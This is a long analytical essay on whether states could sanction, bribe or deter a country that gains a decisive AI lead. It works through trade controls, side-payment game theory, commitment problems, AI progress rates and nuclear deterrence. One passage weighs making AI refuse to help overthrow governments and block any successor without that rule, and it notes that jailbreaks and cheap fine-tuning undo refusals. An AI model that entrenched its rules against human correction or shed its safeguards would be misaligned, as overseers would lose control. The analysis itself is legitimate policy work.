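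China's threat did change American policy. The law firm Wiley's client note *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* states that the Commerce Department suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for the delay to China's October controls. China won this within about a month, before its controls had fully taken effect. But the rule was only six weeks old, and the United States lost little by suspending it. It did not give up its advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that even in November 2026, Trump suggested Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A threat that won the suspension of a new rule might not persuade a government to abandon superintelligence.

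The truce was barely holding in early December 2026. In November both governments extended their main suspensions to 10 January 2027. A week later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to American chips in other countries' data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* explains that reimposing the rare-earth controls would have wrecked the truce. China also had exports to protect, because Washington was planning a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*.

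Each government is also trying to become harder to punish. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that several American agencies accused China on 30 November of trying to stop foreign companies from finding other suppliers. China replied that its laws are defensive. If the accusation is right, China has good reason for the policy, because every new refinery that opens elsewhere reduces its leverage over the United States.

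### Sanctions without the Security Council

Binding UN sanctions, like those on North Korea, need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on mandatory sanctions. If either country won the AI race, it could therefore block UN sanctions against itself.

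Other countries would have to form a voluntary coalition. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 countries voted in the General Assembly to condemn the invasion. Only about forty imposed sanctions. China and India imposed none and bought large amounts of Russian oil.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists penalties that such a coalition might use to enforce AI safety standards. They include ending chip exports, tariffs on unrelated goods, limits on financial transactions and a full embargo. He expects them to work best when many countries act together and set out in advance what would trigger each one. He also thinks penalties that reach beyond the AI industry would be more likely to change some countries' behaviour. But broader sanctions need more countries and industries to accept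 losses, so a coalition might find them harder to sustain.

### Payments, standards and alliances

The winner might also change the systems other countries would use to punish it. The systems it would have to change depend on which country wins.

If the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, it would have little reason to change the payment system, because most international finance already depends on the dollar. Countries that wanted to punish it would have to build an alternative. China has its own cross-border payment network, CIPS, but few countries could move most of their trade there quickly. If China gained the lead, it could require customers to pay for its AI services in yuan. Foreign companies would then need yuan accounts, and a Western freeze on China's dollar assets would do less damage.

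Standards can give a country power over companies beyond its borders. Under the American rule of November 2026, foreign data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries must identify their users. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide companies from those countries with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A country that leads in AI could attach similar conditions to its models, such as refusing access to any company that helped enforce sanctions against it.

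Alliances might come to depend more on access to AI. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy American chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and rivals got none. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew it in November 2026. But a new rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and the Commerce Department says it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. If the United States led in AI, it could make the same threat against countries that joined a coalition to punish it.

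These powers have limits, because threatened countries could turn to a rival supplier if its AI were nearly as good. Overly harsh conditions would encourage them to switch. The leader could reorder the system much more easily if nobody else offered a close substitute.

### The first years after a breakthrough

An AI breakthrough would not immediately give the leader new mines, factories and power lines. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production processes and many small decisions before an army can use it. He thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country makes its defence industry radically more efficient, which he expects to depend more on its government and society than on its AI. An embargo could slow the leader's industry as long as that industry still needed foreign parts.

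Early delays could do serious damage if the economy were growing very fast. Suppose the leader's robots can help build more robots, so that their number doubles every year. If an embargo cuts that growth to 50% a year for two years, the leader ends up with 2.25 times its original number instead of four times. If the old growth rate then returns, the leader will still have 44% fewer robots than it would have had without the embargo. But it would reach any given number of robots only about ten months late, which a government might regard as a small sacrifice for dominance.

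The same ten months could matter much more to a rival close behind. If an embargo also set the leader's AI research back ten months, for instance by cutting off new chips, a rival less than ten months behind might catch up, but a country three years behind would still be far behind when the embargo had lost most of its effect.

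## Could the winner pay other states not to punish it?

Broad sanctions on an AI leader would need many governments to join, but each would rather free-ride and leave the cost to the others. The sanctions on Pakistan and North Korea lost supporters even though neither country was rich, and a country that had won the AI race could offer other governments far more in return for not joining.

Suppose the United States wins, and China asks ten of America's trading partners to impose sanctions. The sanctions will work only if at least seven join. Each partner would lose 8 units under American dominance, unless the sanctions work. A partner that joins loses 3 units in trade, whether or not they work.

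A partner that expects exactly six others to join knows its own choice will decide the outcome. Joining would save it 8 units but lose it 3 in trade, so the United States would have to pay it 5 to stay out. Otherwise, the partner would stay out without being paid. If it expects seven or more others to join, it would avoid the 8-unit loss anyway, and if it expects five or fewer, joining would lose it trade without changing the outcome.

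The United States therefore has to pay each partner at most 5 units to stay out of the punishment. It needs to pay only four of the ten, because the other six are too few to punish it effectively. Dominance is worth 100 units to the United States, so it spends at most 20 and keeps at least 80.

| Partners needed for sanctions to hurt | Partners to buy off | Cost at 5 units each | Price per partner that would use up the whole gain |
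|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | About 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

The United States could pay even less by promising each partner slightly more than 5 units if that partner's refusal to punish proved decisive, and a token sum otherwise. Each partner would then do better by refusing, whatever it expected the others to do. All ten would refuse, so no single refusal would be decisive and the United States would owe only the token sums.

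China could also pay partners to join, but it would need twice as much as the United States, the winner of the AI race, would be willing to spend. The United States would spend up to 100 units, or 25 for each of four partners. China could not know which four the United States would approach, so to be safe it would have to make joining worth 25 units to all ten. A partner whose choice is decisive already gains 5 by joining, so China would have to add 20 for each, or 200 in all.

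The sanctioning countries might do better by penalising countries that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a plan for an international organisation that would certify countries that met AI safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A sanctions coalition could similarly restrict trade with countries that refused to join. That would work only if those countries valued access to the coalition's markets more than access to the winner's AI.

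The example also treats the ten partners as interchangeable, which real countries are not. China supplies nearly all the world's gallium, so it could impose a gallium embargo by itself, and American payments to Brazil or Indonesia would not prevent it. A nuclear-armed state could likewise retaliate alone, whatever other countries were paid. Side payments would most weaken broad trade and financial sanctions.

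### What the winner could offer

Several people have proposed sharing the benefits of AI with other countries, mostly to win their support or reduce inequality rather than to escape punishment. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Any country that joined would be unlikely to help punish the coalition's leader.

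In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. For example, a company might start paying once it earned more than 1% of world output, which is now over $1 trillion a year. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because few expect to earn so much. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites the clause as a way to spread AI's benefits deliberately instead of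 leaving their distribution to the market. But the clause would bind only companies, so a dominant government could still forbid them to send the money abroad.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what a country could share into resources for building AI, access to finished AI systems, and money. Cheap AI services would suit a winner because it could switch them off at any time. Chips would be harder to take back and might help the recipient build a competing system. A winner could also offer new medicines or military protection. Protection might cost it little if AI had made its forces much stronger than anyone else's, but some states would mainly want protection from the winner itself.

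Governments already use AI to win support abroad. Dennis and colleagues mention an American pledge of $100 million in 2024 to expand access to AI in developing countries, and a Chinese governance initiative that has shared benefits as one of its three basic principles. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export American AI in complete packages of chips, models and applications. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation the same month. These offers are far too small to persuade a country to accept another's dominance, but they show that both governments expect AI to bring them some influence.

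The value of an offer depends on what a country could get without it. In January 2025, people in most countries could already use the leading American chatbots, with exceptions including China, Russia and North Korea. If ordinary trade kept spreading AI this widely, the winner would have to withhold something valuable before it could offer that in return for not being punished.

People have withheld valuable inventions before. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Another surgeon published a similar design in 1723, and forceps became standard within about a decade. A winner that held back a cancer drug might have a strong bargaining position for years if nobody else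 could discover the drug independently.

### Why a rival would discount the promise

A country that accepted such an offer would have to rely on the winner to keep honouring it. James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one side is about to become much stronger, it can't bind itself to respect the settlement afterwards. Fearon argued that the declining side may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

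Suppose two countries dispute something worth 10 units a year for ten years. They are equally strong now, but one of them will dominate from the third year. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all 100 units and loses 20 in the war, so each expects 30. If they keep the peace, the rising country can give the other everything for two years, which is worth 20, but will then take everything back, so the other country does better by fighting. A reliable promise of 3 units a year for the remaining eight years would raise the value of peace to 44 for the other country and still leave the rising country 56. Both would prefer this deal to war, but in the third year nothing would make the rising country pay.

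Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make its offer once its victory is clear. China would then have the least power to make the United States keep its word. Delaney adds that even if China could no longer challenge a dominant United States, American leaders might want to weaken it before it could catch up in AI.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. It identifies two problems that AI makes worse. The first is that power shifts, so a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country whose economy has since grown enormously. The second is that intentions change. An American president might sincerely promise restraint, but a later one might not want to keep that promise, and even the same president might behave differently with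 so much power.

Public promises are normally somewhat credible because leaders face consequences for breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt that these consequences would be serious enough to hold the winner to its promises. American voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited the United States, and foreign governments might no longer be able to retaliate. Patell and Guest still expect breaking a promise to have some downside, since a country might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant.

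Side payments can make this problem worse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a country can reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable to punishment, but only if they believe they could punish it severely enough to restrain it. Once four of the ten partners have taken American money, the sanctions coalition can't form. The United States then has little reason to keep paying them, because it no longer fears what they might do together.

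A cautious partner would therefore ask for all its money upfront. If the United States offered 1 unit a year for five years and the partner expected the payments to stop after the first, the offer would be worth only 1 unit to the partner instead of 5. Paying all four partners in full at the start would cost the United States 20 units, which it could easily afford. A partner might take the money and join the sanctions anyway, but a dominant power would have many ways to punish a small country for doing so.

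China could not settle for an early payment as easily as the countries whose help it needs. China would want to know that its government would survive, and the United States can't provide decades of safety in advance. The commitment problem is therefore a much better reason for China to reject a deal than for those countries to do so.

### Can the winner bind itself?

Some benefits can't be taken back once they are given. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. An AI leader could publish the formula for a new medicine, and once other countries could make the drug, the leader couldn't take it back. But publication would also help countries that join the sanctions, so the leader couldn't use the formula to reward only those that stay out.

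A large payment in advance would not reassure China about American intentions. Patell and Guest argue that a United States planning to dominate China would be at least as willing to pay as one that was not, because it would gain more from keeping China quiet until it was ready. The payment would not affect what the United States wants to do later. A deposit that the United States would lose by breaking its promise would be more convincing.

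It would be difficult to find a deposit that still mattered to the United States after an AI boom. Money left with a third party might by then be too small a sum to care about. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that prized historical artefacts might hold their value better, since AI could not make more of them. If the third party returned the deposit after a fixed period, the United States could wait until then to attack China. It might also use its new weapons to seize the deposit, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked China, before the third party could destroy the deposit.

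They consider computing power a more promising deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. It would not need to get the chips back to benefit from them, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If the United States attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

The deposit would have to grow along with American computing power. If the United States kept 30% of its chips abroad and its domestic supply then doubled every year, the chips abroad would be only about 10% of the total after two years, and losing them would be a minor setback. The host would also have to refuse any American offer to pay it not to punish the United States. If four trading partners would each sell their cooperation for 5 units, a single host might accept a payment too.

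Shared ownership could give other countries more than a promise of payment. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that countries build advanced AI together under a treaty that distributes the benefits to all its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a neutral, technologically capable collaboration might also make a race less intense, because its members would have less to lose by falling behind.

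How well this would protect China depends on what its share consisted of. If China owned stock in an American AI company, its rights would depend on American courts, and a dominant government could cancel them. If China had its own copy of the AI and the chips to run it, the United States could not cut it off, but the United States would also have given up most of its lead. Sharing the AI this way would solve the commitment problem by preventing anyone from becoming dominant, so a government bidding for dominance would not choose it. It would also put powerful AI in more hands, and the MAGIC proposal acknowledges that fear of misuse may require more selective membership.

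The last possibility is to build the promise into the AI. Delaney suggests that the United States could use its model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave, to forbid its systems from helping to overthrow foreign governments. The AI would also have to block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. A future president who wanted to break the promise would then have to do so without the help of the country's most powerful tool.

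This would be very hard to do reliably. Users have often persuaded AI systems to do things that their developers had forbidden, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. Patell and Guest explain that China would have to verify both that the American systems it knew about contained the rule and that the United States had no other systems. The second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres. Special chips might one day enforce some limits directly, but they could take several more years to develop.

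Even an AI that kept the rule perfectly might help its owners break the promise. It could design a better drone or sensor for a harmless purpose, and the armed forces could use the invention without the AI's help. Banning every invention with a military use would rule out much civilian research. Requiring each AI to pass the rule on to its successors is also dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals if they discover a mistake.

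These remedies would do little to reassure a Chinese government that was sure the United States would win and then destroy it, but Patell and Guest think China would probably be less certain. If China saw a 20% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that it would then use that advantage to threaten China's survival, the overall risk to China's survival would be 10%. If American assurances reduced the second figure to 25%, the risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to dissuade China from going to war to prevent an American victory. The assurances might also need to last only until China caught up.

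### Buying silence or sharing the gains

If American leaders expected to buy off the sanctions coalition, the threat of sanctions would do less to deter them from bidding for a decisive AI advantage. Suppose they value the advantage at 100 units and see a 70% chance of sanctions that would do 200 units of harm. The expected harm is 140 units, so the threat deters them. If 20 units of side payments would cut the chance of sanctions to 10%, the expected harm would fall to 20 units. After subtracting the harm and the payments, the bid would be worth 60 units, so the threat would no longer deter them.

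The payments would not cover the other countries' losses from American dominance. The six unpaid partners would each lose 8 units, and the four paid ones would each still lose 3 after receiving 5. To leave all ten no worse off, the United States would have to pay 80 units instead of 20, and it would keep only 20. A government that wanted only to avoid sanctions would have no reason to pay that much.

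If the United States could reliably bind itself to that larger payment before it made its bid, the ten partners would have no economic reason to punish it. The bid would also be less tempting. With a prize of 20 units instead of 100, a punishment only a fifth as likely would be enough to deter the United States. This would make it easier to deter a bid that countries still opposed for other reasons, such as the danger of an accident. MIRI accordingly calls for research on combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that a leader will share AI's benefits.

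It matters a lot whether the winner sets conditions on what it shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. If they are right, a winner that offers medicine only to countries that stay out of a sanctions coalition is setting a condition on something other countries are already owed. If it gave the medicine unconditionally, other countries could still punish it, but they would have one less reason to.

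China's main grievance would probably be its loss of security, so it would need a different kind of sharing. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with its competitors to show it would respect their basic economic and security interests. They also warn that sharing the technology itself could make a race worse, because a country that had been too far behind to compete might decide it now had a chance. The United States could avoid that risk by sharing only medicines and money, but China would still depend on American goodwill for its safety.

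## Would AI gains come slowly enough for punishment to keep its force?

The winner of an AI race would need time to build missile defences, replace foreign minerals and buy off a sanctions coalition. Gradualists argue that it would never get far enough ahead to have that time. If AI improves steadily and rivals follow closely, the leader never suddenly becomes immune to punishment, and other states can start to act against it while it can still be hurt.

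In the opening case, China could stop selling gallium as soon as American AI began to give American forces a clear advantage, without waiting for the United States to announce that it had superintelligence. At that point the United States would still need the gallium, and Chinese missiles could still reach American cities.

A close race also reduces the benefit of being ahead. If a slight lead over China is worth 10 units to the United States and punishment would do 200 units of harm, a 5% chance of punishment cancels the gain. If the lead grows until it is worth 100 units, the chance has to be 50% to cancel it.

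### Lead time and the size of the gap

Delaney points out that superintelligence has no exact threshold, so the size of the gap between rivals matters more than who reaches a given level first. The United States would not gain supremacy by reaching some level of AI a week before China, and China would be in little danger if its AI always remained nearly as good.

Lead time is how long the second-placed state needs to reach the leader's present capability. If the lead time is L months and capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

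2^(L/D).

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The table applies the formula to these three lead times.

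| Lead time | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 14 months | 11 | 128 | About 16,000 |

If both countries speed up equally, the gap widens even though the follower is no further behind in time. If only the leader speeds up, its lead time grows as well. Suppose the United States is four months ahead and then doubles its pace, while China's pace stays the same. After a year, the United States has made two years of progress at the old pace and China has made one, so China is 16 months behind. With a doubling time of four months at the old pace, the American lead has grown from a factor of 2 to 16.

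These factors do not measure military strength. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A state whose AI has 16 times its rival's time horizon is clearly ahead, but that number alone can't show whether the state could find its rival's submarines.

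### How fast AI is improving, and how far behind the followers are

METR's original data showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

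A different measure gives a similar answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Each point stands for a percentage increase, so a straight line means doubling at regular intervals. An estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that doubling the computing power developers use for training adds about 4.5 points. If better training methods count in the same way as more computing power, 14 points a year is equivalent to doubling that power about every 3.9 months.

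The followers' position is harder to measure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show what a state could obtain without developing its own. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

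A state also needs chips to run a model it has copied. With a quarter of the leader's chips, it could run only about a quarter as many copies. Delaney therefore doubts that China could always compete even if it had the same models as the United States.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The gradualist case would weaken if AI made AI research much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that test scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human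 researchers still directed the work.

METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), explains that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead because they leave out unreleased ones. METR found no serious bottleneck ahead, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

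If all the leading developers sped up by a factor of 1.9, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months. A seven-month lead would then be about a 10-fold advantage instead of a 3.4-fold one.

Other evidence suggests slower gains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal OpenAI data on the length of research tasks that the company's systems complete 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

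METR's own newer tests show a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) includes results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the models kept improving at work a computer can check, such as coding, but lagged on work requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

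Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips only if each additional point on Epoch's AI capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points, which is only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit.

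Staff using Anthropic's best unreleased model have since told METR that they are 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the multiple they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scores less than five points higher, that doubling means productivity rose by more than 15% per point. But these are informal reports of individual productivity. Research also depends on chips and experiments, so total output would rise by less.

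An acceleration could also stop partway. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI improves only one. Even if the cost of that process fell to zero, overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". A leader might pull ahead during one and then lose much of its lead before it could build new defences.

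### What a full acceleration would do to a six-month lead

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would follow if AI took over all AI research. An intelligence explosion would compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

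The speed of AI gains depends largely on r, which measures how much extra research effort improves AI software. If r is above 1, the growing AI workforce finds improvements faster than they become harder to find, and progress accelerates, while if r is below 1, progress fades. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, but with large uncertainty, and for two of the areas the plausible range extends below 1.

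At the average of those estimates, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast, so developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year.

Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. When the leader hands its research over to AI, it is ahead by a factor of about 2.5. Seventeen months later, after nine doublings, it is ahead by a factor of about 50. The rival would still be only six months behind, but that might not reassure it.

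The calculation assumes that developers will have enough computing power and data, but they might not. Some research could also remain hard to automate, and a single training run can already take three months or more. Even so, Chan and colleagues consider full automation within a few years a serious possibility. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the pace of AI, which in November forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027.

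### Turning better AI into usable power

Better AI protects its owner from missiles or embargoes only once someone has turned it into working defences and factories. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems superior to humans in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

Armed forces also have to adopt the technology. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, complain that the American defence establishment can make little use of the most powerful models. They say it lacks the computers and buys things slowly. They also think China's AI companies and armed forces already work closely together. If they are right, a seven-month American lead in AI might be a much shorter lead in military use.

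These delays are the best support for the gradualist case, because they could preserve the threat of punishment even if AI improved very quickly. If the United States needed three years to build new sensors and interceptors after a breakthrough, China could still threaten it with existing missiles for most of that time.

But the same delays also slow the defender's efforts to fix its deterrent. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Generous and colleagues add that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They say defence planning relies on two clocks, one for weapons programmes and one for scientific progress, and they expect AI to put them out of step. A government might then finish a submarine just as its rival learns to find it.

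Let B be the time the leader needs to build its protection, n the time before the rival notices, and R the time the rival then needs to restore its threat. The leader is protected for a period of

n + R − B.

Suppose the leader builds a submarine-hunting network in three years and the rival notices after one. If the rival needs 11 years to build a new kind of submarine, the leader is protected for nine years. But if decoys and new patrol routes can restore the threat within a year, the rival is ready at least a year before the network is finished, and the leader gains no protection. So if Pimpale is right that a disarming strike would take two to five years, a rival would have enough time for quick repairs, but probably not for a new fleet.

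Generous and colleagues therefore recommend keeping many kinds of weapon ready, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. They expect constant innovation to preserve the ability to retaliate, though it risks a destabilising arms race.

AI could provide some advantages without a factory by quickly searching for solutions that are easy to check, such as ways to break a code or pick out a submarine in sonar data. Generous and colleagues estimate that it might cost about a million dollars for a small team of mathematicians to produce one promising but unlikely idea for breaking codes. AI could generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. The leader would need only one of them to work, even if nearly all the others were useless.

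Chan and colleagues also think a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, though they add that digital defences might improve as fast as attacks. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the rival's own AI was good enough to find and repair weaknesses in its digital defences.

Steady progress overall can also hide a jump in one field. Between 1994 and 2016, scientists' accuracy in predicting the structures of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. A similar jump in submarine detection could weaken a nuclear threat even if general measures of AI showed nothing unusual. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority,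 though they noted that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret.

### Small steps

Slow progress gives other states time to punish the leader, but it may never give them an obvious occasion to do so, as MIRI warned about sabotage. MIRI adds that developers could move towards self-improving AI without aiming for it, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Delaney describes how the United States could keep adding data centres and enlarging its training runs, so that no single step prompted China to act.

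Waiting until the winner openly dominates other states would avoid much of this problem, but the gradualist case depends on punishing earlier, while punishment can still hurt the winner. The punisher therefore has to decide which step toward dominance should trigger it.

Suppose China could do 200 units of harm to the United States today, and new American defences and suppliers reduce that by 5% every three months. The first reduction removes 10 units, and each later one removes less. No single reduction seems large enough to justify a trade war, let alone a nuclear war. But after three and a half years, the harm China could do has fallen below 100 units, and even certain punishment would not outweigh a prize worth 100.

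If the harm fell by 20% every three months, it would drop below 100 units within a year. China would have much less time to respond, but the first drop, of 40 units, would be much harder to ignore.

Delaney gives two replies to the problem of small steps. First, a vague threat can still deter. NATO has not specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would ever do so. Second, a state can show where its limits are by responding mildly at first and then more severely.

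Both replies work better for trade than for nuclear weapons. China can add a licence requirement, then a tariff, then a ban, and withdraw each if the United States stops, but it has no similarly mild way to use a nuclear weapon. In 2025, China announced broad rare-earth controls within ten days of a new American export rule and got the rule suspended. But mild sanctions also give the leading state a reason to find other suppliers, so a state that escalates slowly may have little left to withhold when the danger becomes serious.

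China might also wait because it expects to catch up. Delaney notes that if China can follow quickly or steal the leader's models, it may never face a large gap or need to punish anyone. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's AI methods will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, they might recognise the danger only after China had lost much of its leverage.

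### Which pace would protect the winner?

For sabotage, Delaney sees a trade-off in how fast AI improves. China may not notice the danger in time if progress is too fast, but the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. Progress over months or years would probably give China time to respond. For punishment, how fast the leader can build things also matters.

| AI progress | Building defences and replacing imports | Effect on the threat of punishment |
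|---|---|---|
| Steady, with a close rival | Slow | Keeps most of its force, if the rival does not let too many small steps pass |
| Steady, with a distant rival | Slow | Wears away over years |
| Very fast | Slow | Survives the breakthrough, but only until the defences and new suppliers are ready |
| Very fast | Fast | May fail before the rival can respond |

The evidence from late 2026 fits none of these rows exactly. Chinese developers are still only months behind, and METR's findings come from a single company. But if the acceleration at Anthropic continues and spreads, the third row looks most likely for the next few years, because AI has not yet made submarines or refineries much quicker to build. China could then still punish the United States after an American breakthrough, but only while the United States was building its defences, and perhaps before the United States had used its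 new power against anyone.

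## Can a state make punishment certain before its rival succeeds?

China might still be able to punish the United States for a while after an American breakthrough, but too late to undo it. Suppose American dominance would do China 60 units of harm and a nuclear war would do it 400. Before the United States attempts to gain dominance, Chinese leaders want Americans to believe that China would choose war. Once the attempt has succeeded, China does better by accepting the loss, and American leaders can foresee this.

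The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. If China could make punishment follow an American success automatically, it would not matter whether Chinese leaders still wanted to punish anyone.

Governments rarely want to give up that much control. Schelling also described a weaker threat that "leaves something to chance". In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can make a credible threat by moving closer to the edge, where both might slip.

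In the example, China would not deliberately start a war in which it would lose 400 units. But it might put its nuclear forces on alert if that created a 5% risk of war and a 50% chance of winning back a concession worth 50 units, because its expected loss would be 20 units and its expected gain would be 25. The alert would be a move in the auction of risk that James Fearon describes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks a state could also use a few weapons at a time.

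The threat works because it puts both countries at risk. Suppose the United States could stop most Chinese missiles, so that it would lose 40 units in a war instead of 400. China's expected loss from the same alert would still be 20 units, but the American expected loss would be only 2. American leaders would have little reason to concede, and China would have little reason to take the risk. A decisive American advantage would therefore weaken this threat about as much as it weakened Chinese retaliation.

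### Retaliation without a fresh decision

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, calls automatic response perhaps the ultimate way to make a retaliatory threat credible. His example is the "doomsday machine," which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined but did not want anyone to build. It would destroy the world if a country committed some forbidden act.

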